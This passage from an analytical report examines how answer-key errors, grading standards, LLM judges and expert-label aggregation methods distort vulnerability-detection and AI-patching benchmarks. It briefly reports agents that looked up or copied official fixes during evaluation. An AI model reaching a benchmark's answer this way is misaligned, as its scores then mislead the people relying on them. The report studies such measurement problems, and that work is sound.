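The ranking is only safe if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. Let w be the share of questions the model gets wrong, and s the share that both the model and the key get wrong. The model loses a point whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

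- Measured score = 1 − w − e + 2s

Model A is wrong on 5% of questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the key's, so it scores 86% as before. Model B is wrong on 10%, and its score depends on the overlap:

| Share of B's mistakes that are also in the key | B's score |
|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated mistakes) | 82% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Once the key shares more than three in ten of B's mistakes, the worse model scores higher. That much overlap is plausible when the training data and the test come from the same labeling rule or the same public records. After reviewing EVMbench, a benchmark for programs that run on blockchains, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) warned that public data on security issues often includes disputed and invalid findings, which models and benchmarks then inherit. OpenZeppelin sells expert review, so it has an interest in saying this, but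 the audits of dataset labels earlier in this report found the same problem in ordinary code.

### When the key misses rare vulnerabilities

Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, can collapse even when almost every label is right. Imagine a test of 10,000 functions in which the key labels 50 vulnerable functions safe because nobody has reported their flaws. Only 0.5% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect model always has a measured accuracy of 99.5%. Its measured precision depends on how common vulnerabilities are:

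| Vulnerable functions | Functions a perfect model flags | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the last row, half of the perfect model's findings count as false alarms. A weaker model that found only the reported flaws would have a measured precision of 100%.

False "vulnerable" labels instead lower measured recall, the share of vulnerable functions that a model catches. If 100 of the 10,000 functions are vulnerable and 10% of labels are wrong at random, the key lists 1,080 functions as vulnerable, but only 90 of them are. A perfect model would flag only those 90 of the 1,080, so its measured recall would be about 8%.

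### 1Password, Trail of Bits and the 26% figure

Grading a patch is harder than answering yes or no, because people disagree about what counts as a fix. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study of patches written by two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded. The study covered six recent vulnerabilities whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, using three setups and nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information.

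1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed it, but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it unresolved, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The security firm Trail of Bits replied in September with a post titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises its findings. The two headline figures measure different things:

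| | 1Password | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Every known exploit path closed, with no wrong changes to behaviour and no new vulnerability | The supplied exploit blocked |
| What each side excluded | 400 attempts flagged for seeking out the official fix | Attempts that appeared to use the official fix |
| Result | 26.0% of 6,080 patches | 86% of 3,067 patches |

Trail of Bits also objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. 1Password replied that it wanted to simulate plausible working conditions, including cost limits and mistaken advice, but acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have held the models back. Both positions are reasonable, because misleading prompts are needed to test what happens when a developer misdiagnoses a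 flaw but interfere with measuring what the models can do at their best.

By 1Password's count, clean fixes rose only to 31% when the models received entirely correct information, and fell to 15% when the information was wrong. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, cites a figure from the same study of 65.0% for fixes with correct guidance. That figure may cover different prompts, or include fixes that changed other behaviour. The 26.0% headline figure is an average over one mix of good and bad prompts, and would have been different with another mix.

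### How much of the gap is about facts

The two results are 60 points apart. Because the samples differ, only a rough breakdown is possible, but it helps:

- About 20 points are patches that fixed the vulnerability and wrongly changed something else. Trail of Bits' measure ignores such changes.
- Up to 4.5 points are patches that added a new vulnerability, which blocking the old exploit doesn't rule out.
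- The other 35 points or so are patches that blocked the exploit but that 1Password's graders said had left the vulnerability unresolved.

Only the last group could involve a disagreement about facts. Some of these patches surely leave the flaw exploitable by another route. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper behind 1Password's figures, that the models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths. Even flyingpenguin accepts this finding, because it comes from reading the patches. Trail of Bits agrees that blocking an exploit isn't a full repair.

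The scores also depend on whether the graders were right. Both tested models graded every patch, including their own, and the paper averages their verdicts. According to flyingpenguin, the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

The best-documented grading errors, however, made the models look too good. Copy Fail is a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The official fix that served as the answer key contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. If the other 224 count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%, and the clean-fix rate falls by at most 3.7 points. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches that used the right overall design only moved the vulnerability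 elsewhere, and the graders passed many of them.

This is the shared-mistake problem described earlier. The models that wrote the patches, the models that graded them and the official fix all missed the same bug, so a patch that avoided it earned no extra credit.

More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the vulnerability were also fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, attackers could insert text into a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often patched this by escaping certain characters in the input, but another input might get past the escaping. The proper repair is to replace the component with a restricted one. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether such a fragile patch is a fix, and reclassifying these patches would change the headline again.

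So most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The graders may have failed some good patches, but the available evidence doesn't show that they failed many. Independent experts could check by regrading a random sample of the patches that blocked the exploit but failed 1Password's grading. This wouldn't require any new runs, because 1Password has released all 6,480 patches.

Neither side is neutral. The 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in the initiative and the previous employer of all three 1Password researchers. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research. These ties and criticisms are good reasons for caution, but they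 don't show whether 26.0% is too high or too low. flyingpenguin's charge of disinformation goes too far, because the paper reports its own grading failures. Still, 1Password should have put the 65.9% next to the 26.0% in its announcement.

### Stopping a crash and passing the maintainers' tests

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) directly measures the effect of the grading standard. Help Net Security covered the study in October (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). The study collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects and graded each AI-written patch in four steps. The patched program had to build, survive ten runs of the input that used to crash it, pass the project's existing tests, and then pass the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fix.

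| Model | Crash stopped | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

The existing tests were little help in telling good patches from bad ones, since about 95% of patches passed them whichever model wrote them.

A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints, illustrates the difference. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated an empty array as text. The maintainers corrected the check that decides how to treat the endpoints. Another plausible patch also stops the crash, by raising an error unless both endpoints are text. But PHP is supposed to accept a mixture such as `range(9.9, '0')`, and the second patch fails the maintainers' new test for this.

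Pogorelec attributes the low scores to patches that can block the path to the crash but leave the flaw in place. Some patches do this, but the cruder patch in the PHP example does prevent the unsafe access and only breaks a feature. Le and colleagues also go too far when they write that a patch which silences the crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all". For a server under attack, a partly broken `range()` may well be preferable to a memory error. Failing the maintainers' test therefore means that a patch departs from their intentions, and someone still has to check whether it is insecure.

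The maintainers' tests also reflect one team's view of a correct fix, and a narrow test can reject a valid alternative, as five did in *CVE-Bench*. Stopping the crash is too easy a standard and passing the maintainers' tests may be too strict, so Opus 4.7's real success rate on these bugs is probably between 61% and 90%.

Other results show a similar gap:

| Patches | Lenient standard | Stricter standard |
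|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | 90% stopped the crash | 61% passed the maintainers' tests |
| 1Password's study | 86% blocked the exploit | 26% were clean fixes, according to the graders |
| *PatchBench*, best result under each standard | 97% passed one exploit check | 59% passed broader checks |

Wheeler reports that *PatchBench* (2026), the source of the last row, first ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an older set of 300 tasks, and that the 59% is the best agent's score on *PatchBench*'s own 213 tasks. Those 213 tasks also make it harder to reproduce a memorised fix, so grading doesn't explain the whole difference. Models also improve under strict standards. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) counts correct patches for 33 of 63 vulnerabilities in a 2025 baseline and about 45 for the best setups in early 2026.

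### Scores that depend on the test setup

Le and colleagues also varied the information they gave the models. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%, or from 18 bugs to 23. For the Go projects, showing it readable code that triggered the bug raised the share from 69% to 95%. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose much less, by 8 points for C and C++ and 6.5 points for Go. Two benchmarks that provide different information can therefore give the same model very different scores, even if all their labels are correct.

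Some setups let agents look up the answer. One agent with web search fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's change history and copied an earlier repair almost line for line, as a sensible human developer would have. *CVE-Bench* doesn't give agents a general command line, partly to stop them from searching that history.

In other cases, the setup caused good patches to fail. One agent wrote a correct fix for Fiber, a web framework, and updated a test file to match. The maintainers' new test changed the same file, the two edits conflicted, and the benchmark recorded a failure. In one full run, such conflicts appeared in about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues now restore the affected files before adding the maintainers' tests. They point out that a problem affecting only 5% of cases can reverse the order of two models on a leaderboard, since some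 models trigger it more often than others.

### Checking an automated judge against experts

Experts can't grade thousands of patches by hand, so benchmark builders use language models as judges and check a sample. In a good check, experts grade a random selection of patches without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the builders count how often the judge matches them. That rate depends on how the builders choose the sample. Mierczuk and colleagues used disagreements between their two graders to pick patches for human review. If the 65.9% comes mostly from those patches, it understates how well the graders did overall, and flyingpenguin is wrong to conclude that one grade in three was incorrect.

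A match rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts match each other. Suppose a judge gives the same yes-or-no verdict as an expert 75% of the time, and that all their mistakes are independent. If each expert is right with probability x and the judge with probability j, they match with probability j × x + (1 − j) × (1 − x). Solving for j gives very different judges:

| Each expert is right | Two experts agree | The judge is right |
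|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 78% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 86% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

In the first row, the judge is much worse than the experts. In the last row, the judge is perfect and every mismatch is the expert's mistake. A builder who knows only the 75% can't tell these cases apart, so at least two experts need to grade the same sample. If the judge matches each expert about as often as they match each other, using it is roughly as good as adding another expert. The AI agent in *VulValidate* met this standard on the BigVul dataset.

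The comparison fails if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. An average can also be misleading, because a judge that misses nine in ten cases of one bug, as 1Password's graders did with Copy Fail, can still match experts on most patches if that bug is rare in the sample. Builders should therefore check each type of flaw separately, and look especially at cases where the experts all agree and the judge doesn't. Where the experts disagree with each other, there may be no single right answer, so a mismatch is poor evidence against the judge.

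### What a benchmark should publish about its annotators

Le and colleagues propose that every report on a patching benchmark include the exact prompts, the tools available, the origin of the source code, the definition of success and a breakdown of failures. A benchmark that relies on human judgement should also describe the people behind it:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The number of annotators per item, their experience, and any part they had in building the benchmark or the tested models | Colleagues may share assumptions, and builders have a stake in the result |
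| The exact question, the threat model, and whether annotators saw the rest of the program, the official fix or a model's verdict | Two labels may answer different questions |
| Each annotator's label from before any discussion | Readers can calculate any agreement measure and find the disputed items |
| Agreement for each type of flaw, with the counts behind it | An overall percentage hides blind spots and rare categories |
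| The judge's match rate with experts, next to the experts' match rate with each other | A judge's 75% can be excellent or poor |
| The date of each label and a list of corrections | Exploitability labels expire, and keys contain mistakes |

Individual labels are the most useful item on this list because they let other researchers rescore every model without the disputed questions. If the ranking changes, it depended on whose judgement went into the answer key.

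## Combining the labels of several experts

When experts label the same item differently, the dataset's builder has to decide what to do. Aggregation is any rule that turns several raters' labels for an item into one label or one probability. Each rule assumes a particular cause of disagreement. For example, a rule that removes random slips can make a shared misreading worse.

### Averages and majority votes

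Averaging suits raters who make random, independent mistakes. Let r be the reliability of one rater's scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between flaws. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

- Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, the combined label of five raters has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68. Reliability rises to 0.81 with ten raters and 0.90 with twenty, so the first few extra raters help the most.

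Raters who share some of their mistakes gain less. The table below keeps the single-rater reliability at 0.3 and varies the correlation between any two raters' errors:

| Correlation between errors | 5 raters | 20 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

When raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of raters is no better than five independent ones. Analysts can easily miss this because they usually estimate r from the correlation between raters' scores, which shared mistakes raise. In this example, that correlation would be 0.44, and the formula would give a reliability of 0.80 for five raters when the real figure is 0.54.

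With severity bands, a builder can take either the most popular band or the median, which is the middle rating when all of them are in order. In the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, these two rules give different answers for two of the six vulnerabilities:

| Flaw | Most popular band | Median band | Published band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scripting | Medium (44 of 97) | High | Medium |
| Banking apps | Medium (44 of 99) | High | High |

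The votes on the two flaws were almost the same, and each rule matched the published band once.

A builder also has to choose between combining the final scores and combining the answers behind them. Suppose three experts rate a flaw that lets an attacker read a database over the network. Each of them sees one obstacle that the other two don't:

| Expert | Obstacle | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
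| First | The attack needs unusual conditions | 5.9 (medium) |
| Second | The attacker needs an account | 6.5 (medium) |
| Third | A victim has to click on something | 6.5 (medium) |
| Majority on each metric | None | 7.5 (high) |

All three experts rate the vulnerability "medium", but voting separately on each metric discards every obstacle to an attack that they identified and produces a "high" rating that none of them supports. If a model has to learn severity, the builder should combine the experts' overall severity scores. Combining individual metrics makes sense only if the model has to predict the metrics themselves.

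### When most raters are wrong

In the same survey, only 38% of raters knew what the availability metric covers. Nearly all the others chose the same wrong answer, so this was close to a two-way question. If each rater has a 38% chance of being right, the majority of five is right when three, four or five of them are:

- 10 × 0.38³ × 0.62² + 5 × 0.38⁴ × 0.62 + 0.38⁵ = 0.28

A majority of five is therefore right 28% of the time, less often than a single rater, and a majority of 25 is right only 11% of the time. Majority voting amplifies the more common belief, so it helps only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

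The survey's answers on scope, which split roughly 60/40 in favour of "unchanged" for every flaw, show how hard it is to check this condition from the votes alone:

| Flaw | Official answer | Raters who gave it | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Unchanged | 65% | 76% |
| Reflected scripting | Changed | 39% | 30% |
| Stored scripting | Changed | 39% | 30% |

Someone who saw only the votes could not tell that the majority was right about SQL injection and wrong about cross-site scripting. Croft and colleagues noted in their Firefox study that other researchers had proposed settling conflicts between vulnerability databases with majority votes and combined scores, but that nobody had evaluated these proposals.

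### Estimating each rater's mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) defines the model's central quantity as the share of items with a given true label that a rater assigns a particular label. Because the true labels are unknown, the method alternates between guessing them and estimating the raters' error rates.

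A small table of real ratings shows how this works. Croft and colleagues list ten vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 77, with severity ratings from the bug report, Mozilla's security team and the NVD. To keep the arithmetic short, the table below records only whether each source put a flaw in the highest category that it used for these ten:

| Flaws | Bug report | Mozilla | NVD | Majority |
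|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, V8 | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| V1, V4, V10 | Lower | Top | Top | Top |
| V7 | Top | Top | Lower | Top |
| V6 | Lower | Top | Lower | Lower |
| V3, V5, V9 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The first step is to treat the majority as a provisional answer key, which makes six flaws "top" and four "lower". The second step is to count how each source did against that key:

| Source | Said "top" when the key says "top" | Said "top" when the key says "lower" |
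|---|---|---|
| Bug report | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Mozilla | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| NVD | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The third step is to use these rates to work out a new probability for each flaw. Only V6 changes. Mozilla called it "top" and the other two called it "lower", so the calculation multiplies the share of flaws with each label by the chance of seeing these three votes:

- If V6 is "top": 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.167 = 0.05
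- If V6 is "lower": 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.10

The probability that V6 is "top" is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 33%. The majority label was "lower", but the two votes for "lower" are weak evidence because the bug reports missed half of the "top" flaws and the NVD missed one in six.

The method then repeats the second and third steps with the new probabilities. If V6 has a 33% chance of being "top", Mozilla's vote on it looks less like a mistake, so the estimate of Mozilla's accuracy rises. That raises the probability for V6 to 51% in the next round, then 63%, and eventually close to 100%. The final labels are identical to Mozilla's, even where the other two sources disagree with it.

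That may be the right result, since Mozilla's team knows its own browser best, but the calculation doesn't take this knowledge into account. If Mozilla were just quicker to call flaws severe, its column could look the same. Ten flaws are also far too few to judge how reliable a source is. A common precaution is to start every count at one instead of zero, so that a short record can't make any source look perfect. With that change, the probability for V6 settles just below 50%.

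The model assumes that every item has one right label, that each rater's error rates stay the same across items, and that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. The last assumption is doubtful even here. Mozilla typically published its rating 65 days after the bug report, and the NVD entry followed about 13 days later, so raters at each source could have seen the earlier ratings.

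Dawid–Skene can't fix the scope ratings either, because survey participants chose "changed" almost as often when it was wrong (about 37% of the time) as when it was right (39%). If a flaw starts with a 50% chance of having a changed scope, five unanimous votes for "changed" would raise that to only about 56%, even if the exact error rates were known.

### Databases that copy each other

*Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be trusted?* (Johnson, Lagerström and colleagues, 2018) applies a Bayesian rater model to several vulnerability databases. The model treats each database as a rater and estimates the true CVSS answers together with the databases' errors. It starts with a range of plausible error rates for each rater instead of a single best guess, so a few ratings can't produce the false certainty of the Firefox example.

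Kühn, Relke and Reuter (2023) summarise the results in *Common vulnerability scoring system prediction based on open source intelligence information sources*, reporting that the CVSS ratings were comparable across databases and that the NVD was the most robust source.

Croft and colleagues offer a less comforting explanation for this consistency: the databases take much of their information from the same sources. Copying can make a rater model overestimate the raters' accuracy. Suppose two databases each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently, they agree on 68% of flaws. If the second copies the first's answer half of the time, they agree on 84%. An analyst who assumes independence would then infer that both are 91% accurate, although both are still only 80% accurate.

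A missing rating can look like agreement, just as a copied one can. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, 73% of CVE issuers typically differ from the NVD on at least one metric. That share falls to 48% when the comparison also includes flaws that only the issuer scored and counts them as agreement. NVD analysts told the researchers that people may interpret an analysed entry with no NVD score as agreement by the NVD. Anyone combining labels should count such an entry as one vote.

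So the databases' agreement with each other is weak evidence that their scores are right. The ranking of the NVD as the best of them is easier to accept, but it covers a period when the NVD's analysts still scored every CVE.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's method measures experts' accuracy directly, by asking them questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The expert should believe there is a 5% chance the true value is below the low estimate and a 5% chance it is above the high one. In security, the organisers might ask what percentage of last year's vulnerabilities had a public exploit within 30 days.

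Over 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect about one true value below the low estimate, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high estimate. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are three invented experts:

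| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 52% |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | Less than 0.1% |

The third expert gives the most precise answers and has almost no influence, since half of the true values fell outside the stated ranges.

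For yes-or-no labels, if a rater is right with probability p, as estimated from test questions, and raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for that rater's vote is log(p / (1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% expert would outvote five 60% experts.

Writing good test questions takes work, so it would be convenient to identify well-calibrated experts some other way. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, looked for alternatives in four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants. They describe weighting by calibration as the state of the art, and tested three cheaper indicators that people use in its place:

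| Indicator | Relationship with calibration |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the other experts | Average correlation of 0.41 |
| Experience | No significant correlation |
| The expert's own opinion of their knowledge | No significant correlation |

An expert's agreement with the group is useful for weighting their labels, but its correlation of 0.41 with calibration accounts for only about 17% of the differences in calibration. Weighting by agreement also fails when most raters are wrong, which is when weighting matters most. On scope in cross-site scripting, it would give the most weight to the 61% of raters who got the answer wrong.

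The CVSS survey gives some support for using test questions, since raters who knew the official rules tended to rate more accurately. But weighting the experts' labels would probably help only modestly, because the raters' personal characteristics explained little of their accuracy.

NIST (2022) points out that no ground truth has been available for CVSS, so the experts who maintain its equations rely on their own opinions. Test questions about severity therefore measure how well a rater follows the official rules. Exploitability suits Cooke's method better, because organisers can ask about flaws whose later history they know. For vulnerability labels, they can ask about functions with a reproduced flaw.

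The method assumes that experts who do well on the test will also label the dataset well. An expert who recognises every SQL injection may know little about memory errors, so the test should cover the same types of flaw as the dataset.

### Discussion and re-rating

Experts often settle disagreements by talking. In the CVSS survey, 55% of participants said coworkers always or often review their base scores, and an average of ten evaluators take part in each assessment. A reviewer may anchor on a colleague's score, so an assessment by ten evaluators isn't equivalent to ten independent ratings.

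Discussion helps when one reviewer has noticed something that the others missed. If four reviewers think a function is safe and the fifth has found the line where an attacker's text reaches the database, a majority vote would wrongly label the function safe. If the fifth reviewer shows the others that line, they should change their answer to "vulnerable".

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) warn that group dynamics can also amplify errors and polarise opinions. Suppose five experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is right 84% of the time, but if everyone defers to whoever speaks first, the group is right only 70% of the time. The deferring group's labels still look better because they are unanimous.

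In a safer procedure, each expert first records a label and a reason independently, then reads the others' reasons without names attached, and finally records a second label in private. The builder keeps both rounds. A changed label is more convincing if the expert can name the fact that caused the change.

Agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how reliable the original labels were. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, two researchers sorted 311 survey comments into 21 categories. Their kappa was above 0.75 for 11 categories and above 0.4 for another seven. They then discussed every disagreement and reached full agreement. If they had published only the final labels, readers could not have told which categories were hard to apply.

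Discussion is sometimes most useful when it explains why experts' labels should differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* took conflicting scores to the NVD and six issuers' representatives, then to a meeting of the group that maintains CVSS, where seven more experts commented. They identified eight causes of the conflicts. Some were human errors, but in other cases the sources were right to give different scores, and averaging those would produce a score that neither source accepts.

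### Asking a senior expert to decide

Sending a senior expert only the items that reviewers disagree on can be very efficient. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and a senior expert is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The reviewers agree on 68% of items (64% correctly and 4% incorrectly), and the senior expert decides the other 32%. The final labels are right 64% + 0.9 × 32% ≈ 93% of the time, compared with 90% if the senior expert had labeled everything, and the process takes about a third of the senior expert's time.

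The weak point is the items on which both reviewers are wrong, because the senior expert never sees them. If the reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the result changes a good deal:

| | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Items the reviewers dispute | 32% | 16% |
| Items on which both are wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Accuracy of the final labels | 93% | 86% |

The correlated pair's labels are worse than the senior expert's own, even though the pair looks more reliable because it produces half as many disputes. The builder should therefore also send the senior expert a random sample of the items on which the reviewers agree. If many of those labels are wrong, the reviewers are making the same mistakes, and settling their disputes won't correct them.

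The senior expert should also label the item before seeing the reviewers' answers. Otherwise the third opinion isn't independent, and a confident explanation from one reviewer may decide the case.

### Keeping the split as a probability

A builder doesn't have to settle every disagreement. If four of five experts call a function vulnerable, the dataset can record 80% instead of "yes". During training, the penalty for a model that gives the function a probability p of being vulnerable is then:

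- Penalty = −0.8 × log(p) − 0.2 × log(1 − p)

With a combined label of 0.8, the penalty is lowest when p, the model's predicted probability of "yes", is also 0.8. With a plain "yes" label, the penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a case on which the experts disagreed.

The 80% is the share of experts who would say "yes", which is different from the probability that the function is vulnerable. Suppose there is a right answer, and each expert finds it 80% of the time. A vote of four to one then multiplies the odds of "vulnerable" by 4⁴ / 4 = 64, and the result also depends on how common vulnerable functions are:

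| What the number measures | After a 4–1 vote |
|---|---|
| The share of the votes for "vulnerable" | 80% |
| The probability of a vulnerability, if half of all functions have one | 98% |
| The probability of a vulnerability, if one function in 100 has one | 39% |

The first number is the right target if experts disagree because they reasonably weigh the evidence differently. The other two are right if either the single dissenter or the other four made a mistake. Lehner's *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* treats disagreements as mistakes. Its method infers the raters' accuracy from how often they agree and turns each set of votes into a probability for each possible answer. It then checks how often an automated system matches the most likely answer at different levels of probability. The method can estimate the accuracy of a system that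 is better than its raters, but the estimate would be skewed by any mistake the raters share.

Five votes also give only a rough estimate of how experts are split. If four of five experts say "yes", the share of a larger group who would say "yes" could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A developer with a limited budget could collect 20 or more labels for a few items of each type and use them to estimate how much experts disagree about the other items. For preference data, the developer could also use these labels to estimate a separate flip rate for each type of flaw, then use those rates in the noise-corrected losses described earlier.

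When experts disagree because they assume different things about the program, as with the shop's function, the dataset should record the condition their answers depend on instead of a probability.

### Language models as extra raters

Language models make it cheap to add raters, but extra models help only if they make different mistakes. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, November 2026) reports a comparison by Echo, the software supply chain company that also analysed Claude's severity ratings. Echo has a commercial interest in showing that finding flaws is only part of the work, and it hasn't named the three open-source projects it tested because it is still disclosing the flaws.

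Echo gave the same code to three models: GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. They produced 446 findings. Removing duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker can't reach left 121 distinct potential issues:

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| All three models | 1 |
| Two models | 20 |
| One model | 100 |

A majority vote would have discarded 100 of the 121 issues. The models disagreed mostly about where to look, much as the hired reviewers who searched a whole application did. A model that doesn't report a flaw may never have checked for it, so a missing report shouldn't count as a vote that the code is safe. For an open search, it is better to collect every model's findings and then verify each one. Running all three models cost about $355, so verification will probably cost more.

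The small overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many issues all three models missed. The models found about 48 issues each on average, and the average pair had about eight in common, so one model found about 16% of what another had found. If each model also found about 16% of all the issues, there were about 48 / 0.16 = 300 in total, and the three models together found 121 of them. The true total could be much higher if some issues are hard for every model, or lower if some of the 121 aren't real flaws.

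Severity is a different problem, because adding models won't correct a bias they all share. The models in Echo's test rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in a widely used JavaScript package critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't count it as a vulnerability because the documentation described the behaviour. Testing showed that its severity was low, a rating no model had given. The eight older models in the bug bounty study described earlier also all tended to rate reports too high, and averaging their ratings wouldn't have removed that bias.

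A model can also check labels people have already assigned. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) built CWEAgent, which reads a flaw's description, advisory, code and fix, and picks a weakness class without training on the NVD's labels. A separate component, the arbitrator, then compares this choice with the NVD's label and the evidence. In a test on 100 cases with known answers, the arbitrator was right in 90% of them.

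Across 15,556 open-source CVEs, CWEAgent's choice exactly matched the NVD's label for only 49.7%. The arbitrator judged 31.4% of the labels to be defensible alternatives, mostly because weakness classes overlap, and found that the evidence contradicted only 3.6% (564 labels). Human reviewers confirmed 434 of those 564 as mistakes, so if the system had overwritten every label it flagged, about one correction in four would have been unjustified.

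One confirmed pattern is labeling a flaw by its consequence. The NVD labeled CVE-2026-26014 "exposure of sensitive information", but the underlying weakness is the reuse of random values that should never repeat under the same key. The software encrypts messages using these values, and a repeat can let an attacker recover an authentication key and forge messages.

These mistakes would be hard for the Dawid–Skene model to learn, because it needs repeated examples of each mistake to estimate raters' habits. The 434 errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right classes, and almost 95% of the pairs occur only once. Knowing which organisation assigned a label is more useful, since Nong and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between organisations than between years, projects or programming languages.

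They also found cases where a later NVD update added a wrong class to a record that already had the right one. A builder who always keeps the newest label would therefore sometimes replace a correct label with a wrong one.

### Matching the method to the disagreement

Before choosing a method, a builder can ask experts to explain a sample of their disagreements. The labels alone often don't show whether a disagreement comes from carelessness, a misread rule or different assumptions about the attacker.

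| Cause of the disagreement | Suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Average the scores or take a majority vote | Independent raters who are usually right |
| One rater is consistently lenient | Correct that rater's scores, then average | A set of items that everyone rates |
| Some raters are much more accurate | Weight them by test questions, or use Dawid–Skene | Known answers, or many items with independent ratings |
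| One expert noticed a fact that the others missed | Discuss the reasons, then re-rate in private | Labels recorded before the discussion |
| A few hard cases | Ask a senior expert to decide | A check on items where the reviewers agree |
| Most raters misread a rule | Teach the rule and collect new labels | An official answer |
| Experts reasonably weigh the same evidence differently | Keep the split as a probability | Many ratings for at least some items |
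| Raters assume different threat models | Keep a separate label for each threat model | A record of each rater's assumptions |
| Raters search and find different flaws | Collect all the findings and verify each one | A way to test them |
| One source copies another | Count the two as one vote | The history of each label |
| Everyone misses the same flaw | None, because the labels show no disagreement | Items with known flaws, or a test that runs the code |

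## Preventing disagreement with stated context, narrower questions and executable checks

Many disagreements between experts come from how the question is asked, and collecting more votes on the same question won't fix that. A dataset builder can instead tell the experts who the attacker is and how the owner runs the software, break a broad rating into factual questions with worked examples, or run the code to get the answer.

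### Stating the attacker and the deployment

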